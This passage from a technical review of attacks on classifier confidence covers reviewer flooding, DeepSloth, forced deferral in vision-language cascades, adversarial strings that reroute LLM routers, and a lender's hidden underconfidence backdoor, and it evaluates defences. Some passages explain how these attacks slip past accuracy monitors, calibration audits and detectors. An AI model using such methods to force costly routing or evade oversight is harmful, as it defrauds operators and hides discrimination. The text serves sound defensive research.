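Some experimental evidence supports the idea of flooding reviewers. According to *Confidential Guardian*, Lorenz and colleagues showed in 2023 that if a classifier answers only when its prediction is provably stable, poisoned training data can make it decline many inputs. More cases then need costly human attention. Their attacker tampers with training data or uses a trigger, whereas the hospital's attacker changes the scan.

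Obadinma and colleagues add the example of a self-driving car that fails to brake for a stop sign because it is too confident in a wrong classification. They also list real tools that depend on confidence. One helps radiologists by marking chest X-rays as normal when it is highly confident, and another alerts a company's security staff to behaviour that is probably malicious. An overconfidence attack on a diseased scan that the first tool already misclassifies as normal could keep a radiologist from looking closely. The attacks on these tools are again hypothetical.

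One of Obadinma and colleagues' examples is software that workers on a child-abuse hotline were using to help judge how likely a child was to come to harm (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). They describe the tool as possibly "glitching" and giving workers incorrect scores. Their account involves no attacker, so it is evidence that false scores can reach people who make serious decisions, but not that anyone has caused this on purpose.

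### People who follow the score or stop trusting it

People tend to follow a system that looks confident. Obadinma and colleagues base this on Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) and Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), who studied how confidence affects people's trust in a model. They also cite a 2005 study of mobile phones by Antifakos and colleagues, in which showing users the system's confidence increased their trust in it.

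An overconfidence attack exploits this habit. In the triage example, the 100 errors pass the threshold and no one sees them. When a person reads every answer next to its score, the attack still works, because that person is less likely to question a wrong answer at 98% confidence than one at 55%.

Obadinma and colleagues report that in user studies by Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), a few confident wrong answers were enough to damage both trust and performance, and recovery was very difficult. Correct answers with low confidence also reduced trust, but by less. Obadinma and colleagues use these results to justify studying maximum miscalibration attacks, which produce both kinds of answer.

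If the effect lasts as long in practice, a short attack could lead staff to ignore a classifier long after its scores were reliable again. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time and the classifier 90%. While the person ignores the classifier, they get ten fewer decisions right in every hundred than it would, even though it is working normally. Losing trust in the scores is sensible, however, while the attack is still going on.

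Low scores can also make people change right answers. In the triage example, 90 of the 150 cases sent to reviewers before the attack are wrong, so the reviewers learn to expect mistakes. The attack replaces those 90 cases with 90 that the classifier got right, so all 150 are now right. If the reviewers still overturn one in ten, they add 15 errors to the 100 that passed automatically. Accuracy is then 88.5%, compared with 90% for the classifier alone.

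Nobody can tell from a score alone whether an attacker, poor training or unfamiliar data made it wrong, so people will probably react to an attacked score much as they do to any other misleading score. The consequences can be worse, because an attacker can falsify the confidence only in cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Networks that stop early when they are confident

Some networks use confidence to save computation. A multi-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, attached at several depths. If the first exit is confident enough, the network returns that exit's answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise the input continues to the next exit. An easy photograph may need only a fraction of the network.

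Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, attacked these networks with a method they call DeepSloth. If $F_i$ is the list of class probabilities at exit $i$, $E$ is the number of early exits, and $u$ gives every class the same probability, the attack looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{E} \mathcal{L}\left(F_i(x+\delta),\, u\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The attack works whether a network uses confidence or entropy to decide when to stop.

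They measured the savings with a score called efficacy. It is near 1 if almost every input stops very early and 0 if none does. These are the results for a network based on VGG16, tested on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03 per pixel:

| Attack | Efficacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 88% |
| Label attack on all exits (averaged loss) | 0.85 | 10% |
| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13% |
| DeepSloth, favouring the true label | 0.02 | 81% |

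The label attack made the network faster because it produced confident wrong answers at the early exits. DeepSloth removed nearly all the savings from early exits but also ruined the accuracy. The last version in the table pushes the probabilities to be almost equal, with the true class slightly favoured, and it comes closest to an underconfidence attack. Accuracy still fell by seven points, which an operator might notice. An attacker could avoid this drop by rejecting any step that changes the network's final label, as ACE does.

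Forcing the whole network to run rarely does serious harm by itself, and the attacker has to run it several times to create each altered image. The attack is more worthwhile when the network is split between a small device and a distant server. Hong and colleagues tested a design where the device computes the first exit and sends the image to the server only if that exit's confidence is low. The device sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images, and the network delay averaged 0.5 milliseconds per image. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set, it sent 67%, and the delay averaged 7.4 milliseconds. Under attack, it sent nearly all the images from both sets, and the average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds for each.

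The delay therefore grew 22-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet. The published range of 1.5 to 5 times seems to compare the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image.

A single pattern that works on every image would take less computation, since the attacker has to compute it only once. Hong and colleagues found such patterns, but they lowered efficacy by only 3% to 21% and reduced accuracy by 15% to 25%. Training the VGG16 network on attacked images raised its efficacy under DeepSloth from 0.01 to about 0.32, but lowered it on clean images from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61, so the defence lost part of the savings it was meant to protect.

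### Making a service use its most expensive model

Language-model services now use a similar design with whole models. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a more expensive one takes over if the cheap model's confidence is below a threshold. Users who prefer the expensive model even for easy questions can get it by lowering the cheap model's confidence.

*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this attack to models that answer questions about images. The attack shrinks the picture slightly and adds a patterned border. The attacker computes the border once, using the cheap model's weights, and can add it to any picture. The border has to lower the cheap model's confidence without hiding anything the expensive model needs to answer the question.

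They also wanted the attack to work without knowing which confidence score the service uses. They therefore trained the border to flatten the cheap model's probabilities for each token it writes, by dividing its original logits by a temperature $T$ of 3 or 4:

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

With $T = 3$, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20, instead of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The order stays the same, but any score based on these probabilities falls. Aiming for equal probabilities worked much worse than flattening them. In one test, the whole system was right 73% of the time with the equal-probability border and 90% of the time with the flattened one.

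The border sent nearly every question to the larger model in most settings, and it worked with all three confidence scores tested. The table shows the accuracy of the whole cascade when its operator had set the threshold to send 10% of questions to the larger model. Both smaller models have about two billion parameters.

| Cheap model | Question set | Accuracy without the border | Accuracy with the border |
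|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E2B | MMBench | 74.4% | 89.7% |
| Gemma4-E2B | MMMU | 40.2% | 55.1% |
| Gemma4-E2B | ScienceQA | 74.8% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MMBench | 80.2% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MMMU | 42.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | ScienceQA | 88.4% | 94.9% |

An accuracy monitor would show an improvement here, and the harm would appear only in the operator's costs. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per question and the expensive model costs 10. A cascade that sends 10% of questions to the expensive model costs 2 units per question on average. If it sends every question, it costs 11, which is more than using the expensive model alone.

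The attack's border is 16 pixels wide on a 448-pixel image and covers about 14% of the picture, so it is much easier to see than a small change to every pixel. The cheap model's output may look strange too. On MMMU, the average probability of the first token Gemma wrote fell from 0.87 to 0.04. The models always wrote their most probable token, so no option letter could be more probable than the token written, and the letters on a four-option question would typically hold no more than about 16% of the probability together. Most of the probability must have gone to tokens that do not answer the question in the requested form. Liu and colleagues did not need the cheap model's answer to stay the same, because the cascade discards it.

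The attack also worked when the low-compute models were paired with high-compute models from another family. The low-compute models stayed the same in that test, so it does not establish that a border made for one of them works on another.

In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked text cascades in which a separate small model judges whether the cheap model's answer is good enough. They added a string of text to the question and tuned it against both models. Their attacks raised the token cost by up to 148.9% and the running time by up to 108.9%. Other versions reduced accuracy by up to 84.6%, so the work as a whole is not about label-preserving attacks. These cascades also face the opposite danger, in which an attacker makes the small judge accept a bad answer and the question never reaches the better model.

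Routers are a related target, but they choose a model before any model has answered, so an attack on them does not change confidence in an answer. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) presents strings of text that, when added to any question, made routers choose the stronger model. The strings did not make the answers worse, and they worked on both commercial and open-source routers. In the tests of *RerouteGuard* (2026), similar attacks succeeded close to 90% of the time on two of four routers when the attacker had partial knowledge of the system.

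### When the owner of the model lowers the confidence

A model's owner can also be the attacker, as in *Confidential Guardian*. In the paper's hypothetical example, a lender trains its model to be unsure about applicants it wants to avoid, then sends them through long reviews or asks them for more documents until they give up. Regulators therefore see few rejections.

The paper's attack, Mirage, further trains a finished model, using the ordinary loss for people outside the chosen group and a different target for people inside it. This target is the same kind as in the language-model backdoor described earlier, with nearly equal probabilities and a small advantage $b$ for one class, here the true one. With two classes and $b = 0.2$, the target is 60% for the true class and 40% for the other. If the lender accepts only scores above 80%, it declines everyone in the group whose score is close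 to this target, while the model's labels remain as accurate as before.

The researchers tried this on records of past loans, targeting applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. Accuracy went from 93.6% to 93.7% in this group and from 91.7% to 91.8% across all applicants. They got similar results when they lowered confidence for white men in a model that estimates age from photographs, and for married people in professional jobs in a model that predicts income.

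The attack changes calibration, because the model's accuracy is now far higher than its stated confidence. But a small group has little effect on the average error. In the loan test, ECE rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, which many operators would accept. The error was 0.11 in the bin containing the attack's target scores, so checking each bin separately gives a much clearer warning.

In one image test, the overall ECE is poor evidence about the attack. The researchers lowered confidence on willow tree images, which are 1% of CIFAR-100, and ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.182. Changing the scores of 1% of the images can raise ECE by at most about 0.02, because each image can add at most its own share to the error in the bin it leaves and in the bin it joins. If willow trees were also 1% of the test images, most of the rise came from the other 99%, probably because the extra training changed their scores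 too. The error of 0.58 in the targeted bin is better evidence.

An outside auditor needs to measure these errors without seeing the owner's model. The paper proposes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The check works as follows:

1. The owner commits to a model, which prevents a later switch to another one.
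2. For each case in a reference dataset, the owner proves that the probabilities came from that model.
3. The proof sorts the cases into confidence bins, as for ECE, and computes the error in each.
4. The auditor learns only whether every bin's error is below an agreed limit.

The check has to test whether the confidence scores match the outcomes, because a model with false uncertainty built into its weights could still be proven to have run correctly.

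For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per case on a laptop, so checking 1,000 applicants would take about seven minutes. For the network that estimates age, the researchers put the figures at 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photograph, so checking 1,000 photographs would take almost four days and more than a terabyte of communication.

The check also depends on the reference data. When the researchers removed members of the targeted group from it, the attack became harder to detect. With none left, the auditor has nothing to measure. An auditor who does not know which group the owner has targeted may collect too few of its members by chance, and a dishonest owner asked to supply the data would leave them out.

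A failed check does not prove discrimination, since ordinary training can also leave a model badly calibrated. The researchers recommend treating a failure as a reason to investigate further. A dishonest owner can make failure less likely by choosing a larger $b$, which leaves the group's scores closer to everyone else's. But more of the group's members then score above the threshold, which makes it harder for the lender to turn the group away.

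## Does adversarial training protect confidence?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks that change a classifier's label. Three groups have reached conflicting conclusions about whether it also protects the confidence score. Galil and El-Yaniv found no significant gain in robustness to their attack, ACE. Obadinma and colleagues measured partial protection, but accuracy fell and calibration sometimes worsened. Ledda and colleagues, in a 2024 paper revised in 2025, argue that adversarially trained networks resist confidence attacks without any special defence.

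The three groups' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Adversarial training usually reduces how far an attacker can move the confidence scores, but a strong attack can still move them far enough to do damage. The groups also tested very different networks.

### What the training teaches

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. For each image, the attack searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed image:

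$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\right]$$

The inner attack in adversarial training raises the loss by lowering the probability of the true class. This reduces confidence on images the network classifies correctly and often increases confidence in the wrong class on images it misclassifies. A maximum miscalibration attack shifts confidence in the same directions, except that the inner attack can also change the predicted label. There is therefore good reason to expect adversarial training to give confidence scores some protection.

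There is less reason to expect adversarial training to protect against overconfidence attacks. The attack used in training looks for images that increase the loss, but raising the confidence of a correct prediction lowers the loss. The network therefore never trains on such images or learns to resist them.

### The network that Galil and El-Yaniv tested

Galil and El-Yaniv compared an ordinary EfficientNetB0 with one trained by AdvProp. For AdvProp they cite *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), and as the title suggests, the method uses adversarial examples to raise accuracy. Networks trained to resist attacks usually lose a lot of accuracy. The AdvProp network classified 76.6% of ImageNet images correctly, about one percentage point below the ordinary one, whereas the adversarially trained ResNet-50s that Ledda and colleagues tested classified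 56% to 64% correctly.

The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000. As in the table for ensembles, the shares of worst damage measure how far each attack moved the AURC towards its worst possible value.

| Attack | Budget | AURC, ordinary | AURC, AdvProp | Share of worst damage, ordinary | Share of worst damage, AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.1 | 73.4 | – | – |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 | 45% | 14% |
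| White-box | 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 | 99% | 99% |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 | 24% | 11% |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 | 47% | 44% |

The conclusion that AdvProp gives no significant gain is right at the largest budgets. At the smaller ones, AdvProp cut the damage by more than half, and against the white-box attack with a budget of 0.0005 it helped about as much as an ensemble of ten ResNet50s. That white-box gain has little practical value, because saving the image would erase a change that small. The black-box gain at a budget of 0.005 is more useful.

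Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that adversarial training concentrates on examples that have a very high loss or cross the decision boundary, which take a relatively large budget to make. They expected that training on ACE, or on a range of smaller budgets, might work better. Their experiment did not include any networks built to resist label attacks, so it provides little evidence about them.

### Partial protection at a price

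Obadinma and colleagues did include such networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD) and also took three WideResNets, a wider relative of ResNet, from the RobustBench leaderboard. They then ran the black-box maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 0.05. These are the results for the ResNet-50s and for two of the leaderboard networks:

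| Network | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| ResNet-50, PGD training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| WideResNet, Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 69.0% | 0.137 | 0.248 |
| WideResNet, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) | 62.2% | 0.190 | 0.209 |

PGD training lowered the ECE after the attack by about 0.17 but raised the error rate on unaltered images from 11.9% to 21.0%. An operator who is rarely attacked would see about nine more mistakes per hundred inputs.

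The leaderboard networks kept a lower ECE under attack but were badly calibrated before the attack, and Obadinma and colleagues judge them unsuitable for tasks that depend on calibration. Some of the accuracy gap arises because the ResNet-50s have a different design and were pretrained on ImageNet. The attack was also harsher than the leaderboard's own test.

The last network's small rise in ECE, from 0.190 to 0.209, does not establish that its confidence was well protected. Before the attack, its KS error (0.189) almost equalled its ECE, so its scores were off in the same direction nearly everywhere. Adversarially trained networks are usually underconfident, so this one's average confidence was probably about 43%. If an attacker moved every score to 43%, ECE would still be 0.19, but the scores would no longer help find mistakes. The paper gives no AURC for these networks, so how well their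 scores still ranked the answers is unknown.

### Why robust networks are underconfident

Ledda and colleagues explain the underconfidence with a theorem about two classes, A and B. Suppose an input is ambiguous, like a handwritten stroke that could be the digit 5 or the letter S, and let $z$ be the true probability that it belongs to class A. If the network gives class A the probability $\alpha$, its average loss on such inputs is

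$$-z\ln\alpha - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

This is smallest when $\alpha = z$, so with enough data, ordinary training leads to a calibrated network. Now suppose an attacker can always take an amount $\beta$, the attack strength, from the probability of whichever class is true. The loss becomes

$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the best prediction under attack:

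$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network should predict 0.74 instead of 0.9. Entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.573 nats (natural-log units), against a maximum of 0.693 for two classes. The theorem states more generally that adversarial training gives predictions at least as much entropy as ordinary training.

The formula can be rewritten as $\alpha = \beta + (1-2\beta)z$, where the first $\beta$ offsets the amount the attacker takes from a class when that class is the true one. In the example, an attack leaves class A with 0.54 when A is true and class B with 0.06 when B is true, a ratio of nine to one, which matches the true odds.

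### How far the theorem reaches

Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. Its assumption of a fixed attack strength is a more serious restriction. A class with a probability of 0.05 cannot lose 0.2, and softmax flattens near 0 and 1, so a real attack shifts a very confident prediction less than an uncertain one. The derivation also needs $\beta$ to be below one half, although the theorem is stated for any $\beta \ge 0$. With $\beta = 0.6$ and $z = 0.9$, the formula gives class A a probability of 0.42, which would make the network predict the wrong class.

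If an input has only one possible label ($z = 1$), the second term of the loss disappears and the rest is smallest at $\alpha = 1$, so adversarial training would not push the network toward lower confidence. Most photographs in CIFAR-10 show one clear object, so the theorem probably accounts for only part of the underconfidence in real networks.

The argument that underconfidence leads to resistance is informal. With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary, so if adversarial training leaves fewer inputs that an attacker can push across the boundary, fewer inputs can reach maximum entropy. But an underconfidence attack can do nearly as much harm without reaching the boundary. In the example, the attacker lowers the probability of class A from 0.74 to 0.54, which leaves the label unchanged but raises the entropy to 0.690, just below the maximum of 0.693.

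For overconfidence attacks, Ledda and colleagues argue that a prediction that starts with higher entropy has further to go before it reaches any given low value. This is a head start, and it does not mean that the prediction moves more slowly. Suppose an attack adds 2 to the log-odds of class A:

| Starting confidence | Confidence after attack | Entropy before | Entropy after | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
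| 0.90 (ordinary training) | 0.985 | 0.325 | 0.078 | 0.247 |
| 0.74 (adversarial training) | 0.955 | 0.573 | 0.184 | 0.390 |

The second prediction ends up less confident, so a strict threshold might still reject it. But its confidence changed more than the first's, because softmax responds most to changes in the middle of its range. Real protection would have to come from logits that change less when the input changes, which adversarial training encourages but the theorem does not describe. An operator who rescales the scores to match accuracy again also loses the benefit of starting with lower confidence.

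The displayed definition of the two attacks swaps arg max and arg min, so the overconfidence attack appears to maximise uncertainty. The sentence introducing the definition is correct, as are the losses Ledda and colleagues used in their experiments.

### Tests on 23 robust networks

For the experiments, Ledda and colleagues took 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench. They attacked 8,000 test images from each dataset with PGD, using the leaderboard's own budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Their main measure was the mean uncertainty span, and they also reported signed ECE (positive for underconfidence). The table shows six of the networks, under the names that the leaderboard uses:

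| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under label attack | Mean span | Signed ECE before | After underconfidence attack | After overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: Addepalli2022, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10: Peng2023, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10: Gowal2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 0.555 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
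| CIFAR-10: Xu2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet: Liu2023, ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet: Wong2020, ResNet-50 | 55.6% | 26.2% | 2.033 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.28 |

Nearly all the networks were underconfident before the attacks, as expected from the theorem. On CIFAR-10, only five of the 15 had a negative signed ECE after the overconfidence attack, and the lowest value was −0.06. At least by this measure, the initial underconfidence therefore protected the networks, as Ledda and colleagues claim. In several cases the attack even improved the network's calibration, though it also raised confidence in wrong answers.

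The results on ImageNet were worse. Four of the eight networks, all of them ResNets, became clearly overconfident, with values from −0.12 to −0.28. Wong2020 was almost perfectly calibrated before the attack, so it had no underconfidence to offset the attack's effect, and its adversarial training did not prevent that effect. After the attack, its average confidence was about 84%, although it was still wrong on some 44% of the images.

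The attack's effect also varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. On four of the CIFAR-10 networks, the underconfidence attack left the entropy of some images near 0.1 and raised that of the others to about 1.6. On three of the ImageNet ResNets, many images ended up with an entropy of around 5.2, equivalent to rating about 180 classes as equally likely. This attack could flip labels, which lowers accuracy. An accuracy check would therefore catch some of the damage, and the signed ECE after the attack is smaller than it would be if no labels had flipped.

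A network's robustness to label attacks does not reliably predict its span. Ledda and colleagues report a slight correlation after excluding some outliers. If we exclude only the network whose span they mark as unreliable, the rank correlation between a small span and high accuracy under label attack is about 0.44 on CIFAR-10 (1 would be perfect agreement). It is about 0.55 for the eight ImageNet networks. Xu2023 is in the middle of the leaderboard but has the largest span on CIFAR-10.

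By contrast, Addepalli2022 has low accuracy under label attack and the smallest reliable span. It is also the most underconfident of the 15, with an average confidence nearly 40 points below its accuracy. A classifier that reported the same probabilities for every input, changing only which class came first, would have a span of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which predictions to check. The paper does not measure how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar images.

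All 23 networks had robust training, and no ordinary network was tested the same way, so the results can rank the defended networks but cannot show how much of their resistance came from adversarial training. Ledda and colleagues add that their attack setup is not exhaustive and that entropy from a single network leaves out epistemic uncertainty.

### Unfamiliar images

The last experiment mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 unfamiliar ones and used entropy to tell them apart. In one version the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits from MNIST. In the other, which Ledda and colleagues call open-set recognition, they came from ten CIFAR-100 classes that are absent from CIFAR-10 but look similar. An overconfidence attack then tried to make the unfamiliar images look familiar. (The caption of the results calls it an underconfidence attack, but the text and the direction of the results show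 otherwise.)

The scores are AUROC values, here the chance that a random unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a random familiar one. The attack used a budget of 8/255.

| Network | New object classes, before | After | Digits, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi2021 | 0.818 | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.635 |
| Wang2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.599 |
| Cui2023 | 0.816 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.541 |
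| Wang2023, WideResNet-70-16 | 0.836 | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.589 |
| Gowal2021 | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
| Xu2023 | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

Ledda and colleagues take these results as a clear sign of robustness, since even small changes could make undefended networks more certain about unfamiliar images than about any familiar one. That comparison, which relies on their 2023 paper, is fair for five of the six networks. On the new object classes, those five networks' scores fell by 0.15 to 0.18 but stayed above chance, while Xu2023's fell well below chance. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, Xu2023 accepted every attacked image from the new classes.

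The other five were poor filters even before the attack. At the same threshold, they accepted 51% to 60% of the new-class images before it and 69% to 78% after it. Their scores on digits fell less, but most of those scores were already low. Cui2023 started at 0.602, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Oddly, most of these networks were worse at recognising digits as unfamiliar than they were at recognising new kinds of animal or vehicle as unfamiliar. Ledda and colleagues suggest that entropy, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, is badly suited to inputs so far from the training data. They also name Gowal2021 as one of the two networks most sensitive to the open-set attack, but its score on the new classes fell the least of the six.

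### Training directly on confidence attacks

If ordinary adversarial training protects confidence only as a side effect, training on confidence attacks should do better. Obadinma and colleagues tried this with calibration attack adversarial training (CAAT). For every batch of training images, CAAT makes two copies using white-box attacks that leave the network's predicted labels unchanged, one with an underconfidence attack and one with an overconfidence attack, and trains on the sum of the two losses.

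CAAT did worse than PGD training in at least five of the six combinations of network and dataset. The table shows ECE after the black-box maximum miscalibration attack:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | PGD training | CAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.504 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.397 | 0.079 | 0.264 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 0.419 | 0.160 | 0.324 |
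| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.616 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Vision transformer, Caltech-101 | 0.415 | 0.229 | 0.316 |

CAAT reduces accuracy less than PGD training does. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 84.2% with CAAT and 79.0% with PGD training, and the vision transformer's was 92.2% and 88.6%. CAAT seems to change the network less, which has both benefits and drawbacks.

The training settings may explain why PGD training had an advantage over CAAT. CAAT trains on the white-box attack, which was usually the weaker one. When that attack lowers confidence, each of its ten steps changes only about 5% of the image's values, so about 60% of them never change. CAAT's training budget was 0.05, the same as in the test. PGD training allowed changes of up to 0.1 and moved every value at each step. Its advantage was smallest with the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, where it used only three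 steps, which can move a value by at most 0.01 from its random starting point.

Keeping the label also limits what the network can learn from each image. If the network classifies an image correctly, it might give the true class a probability of 0.99 on the overconfident copy, for a loss of 0.01, so training on that copy barely changes the weights. The underconfident copy stops near a tie between two classes, where the loss is about 0.7. A PGD attack can continue past the decision boundary until the true class has a probability of 0.01 and the loss is 4.6, and a larger loss changes the weights more. If this is the explanation, CAAT might improve with a stronger inner attack and a budget larger than the attacker's. A fair test would give CAAT and PGD training the same budget and number of steps.

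*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) proposes evidential adversarial training, in which the inner attack searches for the change that most distorts the parameters of a Dirichlet model, whether or not the label flips. Training then penalises the difference between the logarithms of the clean and attacked images' parameters $\alpha_k$. If no $\ln\alpha_k$ moves by more than $\rho$, each predicted probability stays within a factor of $e^{2\rho}$ of its original value. With $\rho = 0.1$, a confidence of 0.90 could not fall below about 0.74. The bound holds only for inputs on which training has kept $\rho$ that small, and it does not identify those inputs.

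The paper also compares many existing adversarial training methods under identical conditions. Several raised accuracy under attack but made confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a system that declined its least certain cases made more mistakes on the rest. This is evidence against assuming that a network ranked high on a robustness leaderboard also has trustworthy scores. The adversarial tests used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that flip labels, so they don't show how well the scores of these networks, or of the new method, would separate right answers from wrong ones under an attack that changes no predicted labels.

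## What do detection, recalibration and guaranteed bounds achieve?

Adversarial training changes the classifier. An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and screen its inputs for tampering, correct its scores afterwards, or prove a limit on how far an attacker can move them. Detectors that catch nearly every ordinary attack miss many label-preserving ones. The corrections that lower calibration error most do not improve the order of the scores. Proven limits hold against any attack up to a given size, but so far they are informative only for very small changes to the input.

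### Screening inputs for an attack

Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on attacks against a ResNet-50. Each detector takes a few measurements from an image and passes them to a simple classifier trained to separate attacked images from clean ones.

- **Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID)** estimates, at each layer of the network, how fast the number of neighbouring images grows with distance. It tends to grow differently around adversarial images.
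- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how widely the features normally spread.
- **SpectralDefense** splits the image into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform and looks for traces of tampering.

The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-100, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The black-box attacks use Square Attack and the white-box ones use PGD.

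| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | SpectralDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, flips labels | 90.1 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Black-box, underconfidence | 54.2 | 90.2 | 70.5 |
| Black-box, overconfidence | 63.9 | 78.1 | 52.3 |
| Black-box, maximum miscalibration | 54.5 | 89.4 | 71.6 |
| White-box, flips labels | 93.7 | 99.3 | 100 |
| White-box, underconfidence | 64.5 | 83.1 | 74.9 |
| White-box, overconfidence | 88.7 | 96.7 | 94.2 |
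| White-box, maximum miscalibration | 63.3 | 81.9 | 64.8 |

Mahalanobis distance held up best, but a score of 90 here corresponds to a detector that classifies only 80.5% of the images correctly. If that detector errs equally often on clean and attacked images, and one input in a thousand is an attack, it will raise about 195 false alarms per thousand inputs and have about an 80% chance of detecting the one attack.

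These figures also overstate how well the detectors work. The researchers tried several settings for LID and Mahalanobis distance and reported the best, and the attacks were not designed to avoid detection. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* notes that detectors often seem effective against a fixed attack but fail once the attacker knows about them, so a detector needs to be tested against an attack designed to evade it.

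### Why these attacks leave fewer traces

An attack that changes the predicted label has to move an image's features from one class to another, often through regions where training images are rare. An attack that keeps the label can leave the features among those of the original class. An overconfidence attack may even make the image look more typical of that class, which would lower its Mahalanobis distance.

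The size of the change to the image also matters. The label-preserving version of Square Attack leaves out the initial change to the whole image, and this probably removes much of the signal SpectralDefense relies on. SpectralDefense's fall from 100 to 70.5 is therefore not due only to keeping the label.

In the black-box overconfidence attack on CIFAR-100, the median number of queries was one, because the network was already almost certain about most images and the search stopped after its first attempt. Such images differ from the originals by at most one square. The near-chance score of 52.3 is therefore weak evidence of how detectable the attack is on the images that matter most, the misclassified ones whose confidence starts low and takes more changes to raise.

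White-box overconfidence attacks were easier to detect, probably because each step changes most of the image's values and leaves a trace throughout it. On the traffic signs, SpectralDefense scored at least 94.8 against every white-box attack.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Recalibration adjusts a classifier's confidence scores with a function fitted on held-out data. The simplest method, temperature scaling, uses one temperature $T$ for every input and leaves the labels unchanged. Another method fits a spline, a smooth curve that maps each score to the accuracy observed on inputs with similar scores.

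Obadinma and colleagues compared these methods with two designed to resist attacks, which the following sections explain. Every column of figures in the table except the first shows ECE after the black-box maximum miscalibration attack.

| Method | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100, before attack | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.616 | 0.397 |
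| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.568 | 0.347 |
| Splines | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.405 | 0.104 |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.137 | 0.065 |

On the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling and splines improved calibration on clean images and made it worse under attack. Both methods were fitted to the relationship between score and accuracy on clean data, which the attack changes. On clean images, an answer with a score of 0.95 is nearly always right. By the estimate given earlier, after the attack on this network, right answers had an average score of about 0.44 and wrong ones about 0.95. A useful correction would have to raise the low scores and lower the high ones, and the clean data provide no basis for doing that.

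Temperature scaling also handles near-ties poorly. If an attack leaves the top two classes at 0.45 and 0.44, their logits differ by only 0.022, so raising the top class to 0.8 would take a $T$ of about 0.016. Applying that $T$ to every input would push almost all ordinary scores to 1.

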